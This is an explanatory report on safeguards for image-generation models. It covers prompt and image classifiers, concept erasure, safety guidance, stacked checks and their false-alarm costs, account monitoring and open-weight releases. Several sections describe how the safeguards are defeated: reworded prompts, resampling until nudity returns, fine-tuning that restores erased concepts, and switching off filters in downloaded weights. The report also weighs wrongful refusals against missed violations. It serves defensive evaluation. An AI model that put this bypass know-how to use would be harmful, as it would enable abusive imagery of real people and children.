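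Changing the model helped only a little. In a test on SDXL with ten of the pairs, the best erasure method raised the defence rate from 22.75% to 44.62%. But most of that gain came from the model drawing the two concepts together less often, and its success rate at drawing unrelated pairs fell from 88.52% to 71.41%. A negative prompt, the simplest form of guidance, reached 34.12% and did similar damage.

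Erasure has no suitable concept to remove here. Removing "child" or "arcade" would spoil thousands of harmless pictures, while keeping both allows the combination. The prompt also contains no forbidden word for a blocklist to match and no clear direction for guidance to steer away from. A classifier trained to detect nudity or blood finds neither in the image.

The geometry of image vectors adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the CLIP vectors of combined images tend to lie near or between those of the separate concepts, instead of forming a distinct unsafe group. Consider the simplest kind of classifier, which scores an image vector $e$ as $w \cdot e + b$. If a combined image lies exactly halfway between two safe ones, then

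$$w \cdot \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} + b = \frac{(w \cdot e_1 + b) + (w \cdot e_2 + b)}{2}.$$

The combined score is the average of two safe scores, so it can't exceed the threshold. Real images don't fall exactly halfway, and larger classifiers can learn more complicated boundaries, but they need examples of the combinations to do so.

Training on such examples raised MultiHeaded's recall from 21.46% to 90.56% when the training data included other prompts for the same pairs, but only to 68.26% on new pairs. Providers can train a classifier on the combinations they know about, but new memes and events keep creating others.

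### How far to trust these tests

The most obvious limitation is the age of the image model. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested its defences only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes flow-matching models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as a dominant design. Results don't always transfer between models. Park and colleagues found that SAFREE cut the attack success rate from 69.6% to 30.4% on SDXL, but only from 73.4% to 72.2% on FLUX.1. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) has since used 1,000 of the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* prompts to test a defence on FLUX.1. That paper's "risk rate" is the number of risky images after the defence divided by the number before it, so it isn't comparable with a risk ratio.

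Automated judges add their own errors, so small differences between defences mean little. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three automatic checkers with two people's labels for 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with the human labels 59.0% of the time, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5% and a moderation API 89.2%. In one attack test, Meng and colleagues' detectors flagged 9% of SafePatch's images, but a manual check found none that were unsafe. The TwoHamsters judge had a correlation with human ratings of 0.83 on its own pairs (where 1 is perfect), but only 0.49 on unfamiliar ones.

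Most of the prompts were also written before the defence existed and don't adapt to it, whereas a determined user can keep adjusting prompts to get past a particular system. In Saha and colleagues' tests, for example, ESD stopped most direct prompts but not an attack tailored to the edited model. Park and colleagues list attackers who know how a defence works internally as an unsolved problem for their own method.

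*InGuard* (2026) points out that most image-safety benchmarks release only risky prompts. A system could get a perfect score on such a benchmark by refusing everything, so the benchmark's results need to be read alongside those from a test of harmless but borderline requests.

The value of each position also depends on who is using the system. The percentages in this table are risk ratios or attack success rates from the tests above, which all used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

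| Position | Harmless request | Plain request for a violating image | Reworded request | User with the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Can't prevent accidental violations; may block innocent wording | Strong on explicit pornography (1.3% with the text classifier), weak on logos (62.7%) | Much weaker: up to 52% with the text classifier and 64% with the blocklist | No protection, because the user can leave it out |
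| Concept erasure | Makes accidental violations rarer; may spoil related subjects | Depends on the method: 3.2% to 67.0% for explicit pornography | 11.4% with UCE and 45.6% with ESD on one set of sexual prompts | Some protection, which the user can try to undo |
| Safety guidance | Makes accidental violations rarer; may alter innocent pictures | Useful against violence (17.9% to 24.5%), poor against explicit pornography (about 87%) | 27.8% with SAFREE and 64.6% with SLD on the same sexual prompts | No protection, because the user can switch it off |
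| Image classifier | Can catch accidental violations; may block innocent pictures | Good only at what it has learned: 17.2% or 83.4% for explicit pornography | Only 4 to 12 points worse than with plain requests | No protection, because the user can leave it out |

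## What stacking checks adds and what it costs

No safeguard in those tests did well against every kind of harm, and most commercial systems use several. The benefit of adding a second check depends on how much it catches that the first one misses.

### Misses multiply and false alarms add up

Suppose a system blocks a request whenever either of two checks flags it. Doctors combine medical tests in the same way, and Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this the "OR" rule. A violating image gets through only if both checks miss it. If the first check misses a share $m_1$ of violating images, the second misses $m_2$, and their errors are unrelated, the share that both miss is

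$$m = m_1 m_2.$$

A harmless request gets blocked if either check raises a false alarm. With false-positive rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, again unrelated, the combined rate is

$$f = f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2.$$

Even if the errors are related, $f$ can't exceed $f_1 + f_2$, which it reaches when the two checks never flag the same harmless request.

The table applies these formulas to identical checks that each catch 80% of violating images and block 2% of harmless requests.

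| Number of checks | Violating images missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.8% |

The second check stops 16 more of every 100 violating images, the third 3.2 more and the fourth 0.64 more, but each of them also blocks about 2 more of every 100 harmless requests.

Adding a second check lets a provider make the first one less strict. Two checks that each catch 68.4% of violating images catch 90% together, and with looser thresholds, each raises fewer false alarms than it would if it had to catch 90% alone. Fanshawe and colleagues note that a computer search can find thresholds that meet a target for a whole sequence of tests when the performance of every test is known.

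The opposite arrangement, the "AND" rule, blocks only when both checks flag a violation. With the checks in the table, it would block 0.04% of harmless requests but catch only 64% of violating images. That catch rate is too low for blocking most content, but the rule may suit a decision such as banning an account, where a mistake does more damage.

In practice, errors are often related. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the general formula, which in the notation used here is

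$$m = m_1 m_2 + \text{cov}.$$

The covariance, $\text{cov}$, is positive when the checks tend to miss the same images. In the worst case, the weaker check catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Overlap helps with harmless requests, because two checks that make the same false alarms block fewer people than two that make different ones.

Calculations for combined tests often leave out the covariance. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the math and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' results are related. OpenAI did publish the overlap between checks for one image system.

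### ChatGPT Images 2.0, layer by layer

OpenAI generated 3,112 images with ChatGPT Images 2.0 from prompts designed to produce violations. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then worked out which violating images each layer of checks would have stopped. For thinking mode, the first run produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

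| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| **Share of violating images** | | |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
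| **Share of all images** | | |
| Violating and missed by both | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Treating the layers' misses as independent is a good approximation here. In standard mode, it predicts about 20 missed images, and the layers missed 27. The prompt layer caught 78% of the violating images that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where the second test finds fewer of the cases that the first one missed when the two tests are positively dependent. In thinking mode, the prediction was 56 missed images and the result was 58, a difference that could easily be chance.

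Zhang and colleagues' tests on harmful combinations, described in the previous section, fit the formula too. Their text classifier missed 16.93% of the harmful samples and the image classifier Q16 missed 47.07%. The product of these rates is 8.0%, close to the 7.9% that the two classifiers missed together.

In standard mode, the prompt layer caught only 60 violating images (8.8% of the total) that the image layer would have let through, but without it, misses would have risen from 27 to 87. The prompt layer would also have stopped another 469 requests that the image layer could have handled. Checking those prompts first saves computing time but doesn't change which images get through.

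OpenAI's figures may be too favourable because they count only images that the grader judged violating. If the grader has the same weaknesses as the checks, the 685 images exclude some violating ones that the grader and both checks missed. OpenAI also published no false-positive rate for either layer, so the figures don't show how many harmless requests the second layer blocks.

### Lower recall without more violations

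The checks missed 12.5% of violating images in thinking mode, over three times the rate in standard mode. But missed violations made up almost the same share of all images in both modes, because thinking mode redirects many harmful requests before drawing and so generates far fewer violating images.

Recall is probably lower because the model redirects the most obvious requests, leaving the subtle ones for the checks. Suppose 100 hostile requests would each produce a violating image. The checks catch all 80 of the obvious ones and miss 4 of the 20 subtle ones, so recall is 96%. If the model redirects 70 of the obvious requests and none of the subtle ones, 30 violating images remain and the checks still miss 4, so recall falls to 87%. The user sees 4 violating images in both cases.

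These invented numbers come close to the published ones and suggest that redirection mostly replaced blocks that would have happened anyway. If redirection had been equally likely for images the checks would catch and images they would miss, recall would have stayed at 96.1%, and violations that got through would have made up about 0.26% of all images instead of the actual 0.84%.

The true benefit could be somewhat larger, since the standard-mode figure is based on only 27 images and is subject to sampling error. The checks may also work less well in thinking mode for other reasons. For instance, the model can search the web and add material that a check on the user's prompt would miss. Even when redirection prevents no additional violations, the user gets a picture instead of a refusal.

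### Shared blind spots

Every check can miss the same type of content even if the average miss rate is low. Suppose 90 of 100 violating images are of familiar kinds, and each of two checks independently catches 90% of them. Neither check recognises the other 10. Each check therefore misses 19 images, and the formula for independent errors gives a combined miss rate of 3.6%. The actual rate is 10.9%, and a third check with the same blind spot would lower it only to 10.1%.

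Harm that depends on local knowledge is one such blind spot. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but are offensive in one region. Of the prompts tried on five image systems, 96.3% got past both the text and image filters. Compositional harm can be another blind spot when the wording gives no hint of it. Giving one check the missing knowledge does more to reduce such gaps than adding another general-purpose check.

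### What a third layer cost GPT-4o

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generator is a rare case of a company publishing both the benefits and the drawbacks of stacking checks. OpenAI first tested the system with two checks, one that blocked prompts and one that blocked finished images. It then added a third by letting the chat model refuse requests.

On conversations adapted from human testers' attacks, the third layer raised the share of safe outcomes from 0.955 to 0.971, but the share of acceptable requests that the system accepted fell from 0.941 to 0.856. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates and adds other test sets. The last two rows cover subject areas within the human testers' attacks.

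| Test set | Unsafe results, two layers | Unsafe results, three layers | Wrongly refused, two layers | Wrongly refused, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers' attacks | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts resembling real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
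| Erotic images | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |

On the human testers' attacks, the chat model stopped about 36% of the unsafe results that the other two layers had let through. It also refused about 9% of the acceptable requests that they had accepted. The change was largest for violent, abusive or hateful images, where the chat model nearly halved the unsafe results but more than doubled the wrongful refusals, to one in five acceptable requests.

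On prompts resembling real use, the extra layer removed about 4% of the remaining unsafe results, and wrongful refusals rose by 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts were in this set, so changes this small may be due to chance. The prompts came from across OpenAI's safety categories, which may be why the unsafe rate was higher than on the attack sets.

Whether a layer is worth adding depends on how common violating requests are and how bad each error is. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are violating, $\Delta m$ the reduction in the miss rate and $\Delta f$ the increase in wrongful refusals. With $C_m$ as the cost of a miss and $C_b$ the cost of a wrongful refusal, as before, the extra layer is worthwhile when

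$$\pi\,\Delta m\,C_m > (1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,C_b.$$

If 1 request in 1,000 is violating, and a third layer lowers the miss rate and raises the wrongful refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points each, the layer is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That weight is reasonable for sexual images of children but hard to justify for a cartoon with too much blood. A provider could therefore use the third layer for only some categories.

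### When guidance works against erasure

The calculations so far assume that adding one safeguard doesn't change how the others work. This is reasonable for two separate classifiers, but erasure and safety guidance both act through the image model, so one can change how the other behaves.

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this combination on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased nudity or violence at four strengths using DUO, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of unsafe and safe images. They then added SLD or SAFREE, the two guidance methods described earlier, with the usual lists of unwanted words.

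The table shows the share of prompts that ended in a safe image. The last two columns are for the proposed fix, which replaces the word list with a learned vector.

| Erasure | Erasure alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD, learned vector | With SAFREE, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nudity** | | | | | |
| Strongest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Strong | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
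| Light | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| Lightest | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| **Violence** | | | | | |
| Strongest | 60.7% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Strong | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| Light | 61.3% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| Lightest | 18.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% | 76.0% | 83.3% |

With word lists, guidance often added little, and in four of the 16 combinations it made the result worse. The paper's title overstates the problem, though, because ordinary guidance tripled the share of safe images when violence erasure was at its lightest. The test sets were small, with 95 prompts for nudity and 150 for violence, so differences of a few points mean little.

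Shin and colleagues' explanation is that an erased model no longer responds to the words on the list. If erasure has cut the link between the word "nudity" and its meaning, SLD can no longer use that word to find the direction to avoid.

Some erasure methods could even reverse SLD's push. In the earlier ESD example, the concept's name changed one number in the grid by +0.10 before erasure and by −0.10 afterwards. SLD subtracts that change, and subtracting −0.10 raises the number, so SLD now pushes the image towards the forbidden content wherever it acts.

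DUO doesn't train the model on ESD's target, so this calculation shows how guidance can backfire but doesn't explain Shin and colleagues' results. The explanation also fits SLD better than it fits SAFREE, which mainly compares text-encoder vectors before the denoiser processes them.

The fix uses a learned vector, an embedding like those that brought back erased concepts in the tests described earlier. Shin and colleagues learned one for each erased model from harmful images that the original model had generated, which took about 15 minutes each. A vector learned for one erased model also worked on the other three, where at least 90% of the images generated from nudity prompts were safe.

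But guidance with the learned vector changed the pictures more. Shin and colleagues scored each picture's similarity to the original model's image, with 1 meaning identical. With the lightest nudity erasure, adding SLD and the learned vector gave 93.7% safe images and a similarity of 0.71. The second-strongest erasure without guidance did about as well, at 92.6% and 0.70. The combination had a clearer advantage for violence. Light erasure with SLD and the learned vector gave 88.0% safe images and a similarity of 0.69, compared with 75.3% and 0.63 for the second-strongest erasure alone.

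Neither comparison measures the effect on harmless requests, which would matter most to a provider. The method also needs a set of harmful images to learn from, which rules it out for material that is illegal to possess. A provider that combines erasure with guidance should at least test them together, since methods that work well separately may not work well in combination.

### What happens after 100 tries

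If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of producing a violating image that gets through, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p$ = 1% and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 1% rate is realistic for hostile prompts. OpenAI reports a rate just under 1% for Images 2.0 and, on a different test set, 1.09% for one of the two Images 2.5 models. At a 1% rate, someone has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. Another check that cut the rate to 0.1% would raise that number to 693, which is a serious obstacle for a person typing prompts but a minor one for a program.

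The formula's result can be too high or too low, because real attempts aren't independent. Suppose half of all prompts never work and the other half work 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but someone who picks a prompt and repeats it 100 times has only a 43% chance of success. Someone who changes the prompt after each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because they can learn from the refusals what triggers the checks.

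Repeating the same prompt takes no skill and can succeed. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 200 prompts for nudity on several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which other researchers' methods had erased nudity. They first generated one image per prompt from a fixed starting noise. For the prompts that passed, they generated images from 20 other random starts without changing the wording.

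Nudity came back in 7% of those images with ESD, 12% with Receler, 22% with MACE, 25% with UCE and 31% with the guidance method SAFREE. A user gets a new random start just by asking for another picture.

Although one safe image doesn't show that a prompt is safe, a test with one image per prompt can still estimate the average failure rate well. ESD failed on 14.0% of images with the fixed starts and 12.75% with the random ones.

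Komaei Koma and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how erasure methods train. A classifier checks which starting points still lead to the forbidden content, and training concentrates on those. This lowered the share of images in which nudity came back from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 25% to 10% for EAP, another erasure method. The best result, with a method called ACE, was 0.5%. At that rate, a set of 20 independent images would still have about a 10% chance of including nudity.

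### Monitoring accounts as well as images

A check that evaluates each request separately handles a person's hundredth attempt the same way as the first. But someone who needs many attempts usually gets blocked repeatedly first, and a provider can act on that pattern before an attempt succeeds.

The figures for Images 2.0 roughly indicate how much warning a provider would get. In standard mode, the two layers caught 658 violating images and missed 27, or about 24 catches for every miss. In thinking mode, they caught 406 and missed 58, or only 7 catches for every miss.

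Suppose a provider suspends an account after five catches. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a violating image gets through before the fifth catch is 1 − 0.961⁵, or 18%, in standard mode. In thinking mode it is 1 − 0.875⁵, or 49%. Without suspensions, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 57% or 58% in either mode.

Thinking mode's lower recall therefore matters once the provider counts attempts, even though it made almost no difference per attempt. A redirected request produces a safe image and may leave no record of a block. The provider can make up some of the difference by recording redirected requests too. Flags on hostile prompts that happened to produce safe images would help in both modes, but the calculation leaves them out.

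Microsoft describes such a system for Azure OpenAI, its service for businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Classifiers label harmful text and images in requests and results and rate their severity. A second stage looks for patterns across a customer's use and gives higher scores to frequent or severe violations and to signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards.

An AI model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft employees can review it when the automated review's confidence is too low. Customers usually get a chance to explain or fix the problem, but severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. Some customers with confidential data can opt out of human review, though Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate.

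The customer in this system is often a company with many users of its own. One persistent user may be hard to spot in that company's traffic, and suspending the company would cut off everyone else. According to its data privacy page, updated in October 2025, Microsoft may slow down an account instead of suspending it. A business that offers image generation to the public would need to track its own users to tell them apart.

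OpenAI uses a similar approach for biological misuse of Images 2.0. It combines flags from the image monitor with other automated signals and human review, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. Neither company has published how often its account monitoring catches abusers or penalises innocent users.

False alarms also accumulate for innocent users, faster for some than for others. At the 0.7% rate from OpenAI's tests with realistic prompts, fewer than 1 in 1,000 people would get five wrongful refusals in 100 requests, if the errors were random. A medical illustrator whose requests resembled the borderline ones in OpenAI's attack tests might face a rate closer to 14.4%, and would then almost certainly reach five. A fixed limit would suspend some people because of their work, so a reviewer needs to look at what they asked for before the provider closes the account.

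## Models that users run themselves

A provider can monitor accounts only if people generate images on its servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer, so nobody counts their failed attempts.

A user who runs a model themselves can leave out prompt filters, safety guidance and image classifiers, which aren't part of the weights. Stable Diffusion's image filter, for example, was trivial to switch off, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people came to use open models for sexual fakes. Only safeguards in the weights come with every copy, and the developer can't recall those copies if someone later finds a fault.

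Kamachee and colleagues compare two releases from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers, with filters and account suspensions, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual fakes of particular people. Stability AI let people download Stable Diffusion, and modified versions became common tools for making them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open weights, because OpenAI had also filtered its training data. Closed access doesn't guarantee safety. In January 2026, users of xAI's closed model Grok generated 7,751 sexualised images in one hour.

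### FLUX.2's safeguards

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announced a family of image models, some open-weight. The largest open one, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters, and a compressed version runs on consumer graphics cards. Smaller [klein] models followed. The company has since released a successor, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) says the release includes a base model for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is therefore a normal use of these models as well as a way to attack them.

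Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) describes safeguards at four stages. Before training FLUX.2, the company filtered out several kinds of nude and pornographic images, along with known child abuse images. It then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress particular concepts, covering both typed requests and edits to uploaded pictures. The licence for its most capable open models requires users to run filters, which the company supplies. After release, the company looks for abuse, sends takedown requests to websites and can ban users.

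Only the first two stages change the weights. The licence may influence a business with a reputation to protect, but Black Forest Labs can't know whether someone at home has removed the filter. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open-weight models "effectively unenforceable". The terms also vary within the family. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry lists FLUX.2 [dev] as a gated download under a non-commercial licence. The 4-billion-parameter [klein] models have the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require anyone to run a filter.

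### What the Cinder test measured

Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the five open-weight FLUX.2 models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts to check whether the models would produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or sexual images of children, and people labelled the results. Cinder also tested earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and open-weight models from other companies.

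The company reports that its fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with the earlier checkpoints. It also reports that the released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The small [klein] models, which people are most likely to run at home, had the fewest.

Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and published the results itself. Its chart shows each model's rate only relative to the worst one, Hunyuan Image 3.0. Absolute rates matter a great deal when nobody limits the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and a rival model failed on 20% of them and FLUX.2 on 2%, a user would have an even chance of getting a violating image within 4 attempts on the rival and 35 on FLUX.2. The extra attempts would barely delay a persistent user, but the same tenfold reduction,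 from 1% to 0.1%, could stop many casual users.

The comparison also differed between models, because those that can't edit pictures were tested only with text prompts. The company published no results for harmless requests, so the test doesn't show whether the suppression spoils ordinary pictures of people, such as those at a swimming pool.

The most important limitation, which the company itself states, is that the test "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker needs. That is plausible, but the Cinder test provides no evidence for it. Such evidence is rare elsewhere too. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of a safety test after fine-tuning in the documentation for ten popular open-weight video models.

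### How often fine-tuning brings concepts back

Erased concepts can return even when nobody is trying to recover them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the models on other material. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. The table shows how often a detector found the erased content before and after fine-tuning, for five of the seven methods they tested. "Unsafe" covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

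| Method | Celebrities: before | After | Objects: before | After | Unsafe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

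Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. UCE's erasure barely changed, although UCE had left so much unsafe content in place that fine-tuning had less to restore. A business that fine-tunes an erased model on harmless pictures could therefore lose the safeguard without noticing, and should test the model again afterwards.

Training on other celebrities does not push the model to reconnect an erased name to a face, so UCE's stability is compatible with the earlier evidence that it leaves concepts in the weights. Training on the erased concept itself does encourage such reconnection, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a test of this with Van Gogh's style. After brief further training by someone with the weights, the erasure held in only 1.5% to 18.5% of images for ESD, UCE and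 two other methods. It held in 72.5% for AdvUnlearn, a method designed to withstand hostile prompts, and in none for the paper's own method, which had started at 99%. Easy recovery is a serious weakness in a public release, although the paper suggests it may be useful if the reason for erasing a concept no longer applies.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the accidental returns with a simplified, linear diffusion model. Fine-tuning changes the weights along certain directions, and some of these may overlap with the directions that the erased concept used. They prove that

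$$\lVert P_C \nabla L_t \rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the size of the training update along the erased concept's directions. On the right, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the training image, and $\gamma$ measures the smallest overlap between the training directions and the erased ones. The paper concludes that some of the concept inevitably returns whenever the two sets of directions overlap. The formula supports a weaker claim, because $\gamma$ is a minimum. If even one training direction has no overlap with the erased ones, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula does not guarantee any return. The general idea still helps explain the celebrity results, since different faces share many features.

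### Making erasure harder to undo

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use similar geometry as a defence. They give an already erased model some extra training, but first remove part of each update $g$:

$$g' = g - gP$$

Here $P$ picks out the directions that the model uses for things resembling the erased concept. Pearls and eggs protected the erasure of golf balls better than tennis balls and footballs did, apparently because the network responds to how things look, not which category they belong to.

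Without this hardening, fine-tuning brought the concept back in three of eight combinations of method and concept. The concept stayed erased in four, and in the last one UCE had failed to erase golf balls before fine-tuning began. With ESD-u, hardening lowered the peak recognition rate for Van Gogh's style from 71.4% to 28.6%, which the paper counts as no return because it is just under its 30% cut-off. For golf balls, hardening delayed the return from the first of ten checkpoints to the fourth with ESD-u, and made no difference with ESD-x. The abstract's claim that later fine-tuning "cannot undo" the erasure is therefore too strong.

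The method is at least quick, taking about six minutes per model. An older defence, Meta-Unlearning, takes about two hours and makes related harmless concepts break down when someone tries to retrain the erased one. Kamachee and colleagues also cite a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual content while still letting the model learn from harmless images. These results suggest that developers can make recovery harder, but not that they can prevent it.

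### Filtering the training data instead

If a model never learned a concept, fine-tuning has less to revive. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering by training the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from hostile prompts.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
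|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The original collection was 1.2% unsafe, so filtering it reduced unsafe output by about a fifth. The paper's headline reduction is larger, about 10 percentage points on hostile prompts, but it is measured against the collection with 5% unsafe images, which the researchers made by adding duplicates. On harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images.

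Some of the remaining 16.6% might have come from unsafe pictures that the filter missed. To check, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four classifiers all labeled safe, but the rate was still 13.6%. They suspect that the model combines harmless things it has learned into harmful pictures. Replacing the text encoder with one trained for safety helped more, lowering the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

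Weng and colleagues write that retraining on filtered data often makes a model's images worse, but Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality. Overall quality scores can still miss damage to particular subjects, as they do with erasure. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found such damage when they removed pictures of children from the training data. The filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to draw young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother".

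Child-safety organisations recommend filtering images of children out of collections that also contain adult sexual images, because a model could combine the two. The best of more than 20 detectors found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions. Creţu and colleagues tested how well filtering works using a harmless substitute, images of a child wearing glasses. A user without access to the weights needed at most 12 prompts to have a high probability of getting such an image. A user with the weights could train the model further, which removed nearly all of the protection and could reintroduce the concept even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current child filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

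Even fine-tuning on harmless pictures weakens the benefit of filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their fully filtered model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. More realistic images may explain part of the rise, since the unsafe rates of the models trained on unsafe pictures also rose, though by less. The fully filtered model remained safer than the one trained on the most unsafe pictures, but the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

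None of these papers compares filtering and erasure on the same model after the same fine-tuning. Erasure is much cheaper and, for a narrow concept such as nudity, can remove more at first: in the tests described earlier, ESD-u left far fewer nude images than the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced. But it often leaves knowledge that further training can reconnect. A developer of an open model has good reason to do both, as Black Forest Labs does. (Friedrich works there, and the company provided computing resources for *No Safe Dose*.)

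*Pristine Models* (2026) describes a method in which the developer trains on all the data but encourages the model to store what it learns from unsafe images in a removable part. The aim is to keep the general visual knowledge in those images, such as composition, without the forbidden concepts. The developer would have to remove that part before publishing the weights, because users could otherwise keep it.

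### What hosts can still do

Most people who want a modified model download one that somebody else made, often as an adapter. Civitai, a site for sharing such models, reported that users trained 446,000 adapters there in 2024. Sites that host these files can check uploads, remove models made for abuse and respond to takedown requests, though they can't delete copies people already have.

In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, another large host. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A ban on one site achieves much less if other sites are slow to act.

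Kamachee and colleagues also used Civitai to examine the effect of filtering. They counted 37,075 sexual models based on Stable Diffusion 1 and only 186 based on version 2, whose developer had filtered out adult images. But the ratios of sexual to harmless models were 0.49 and 0.20, so the number of harmless models also fell, from about 75,700 to 930. Most of the drop is therefore due to low adoption of version 2. The roughly 60% fall in the ratio is a better guide to how filtering changed what people used the model for, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

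### Is raising the cost enough?

Creţu and colleagues propose a demanding standard. A model is secure against a particular attacker if

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max},$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to modify the model, $t_2$ the time to make and check one image, and $Q$ the number of attempts that gives a high chance of success. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, which could be 20 years. If 1% of attempts succeed, a 95% chance takes 299 attempts, or about 50 minutes at 10 seconds each. For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues therefore want modification to take about as much effort as training from scratch. No safeguard described here comes close.

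Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can reduce harm even when they fall well short of that standard. Many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and a modest obstacle may put them off. The researchers compare this with piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the material.

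A safer release doesn't remove the unsafe models already in circulation. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) points to open-source face-swapping tools dating back to 2017, which support nearly 200 programs for making fake nudes. Current technical safeguards barely affect these tools. Many users responded to the safer Stable Diffusion 2 by staying with version 1, which was still available.

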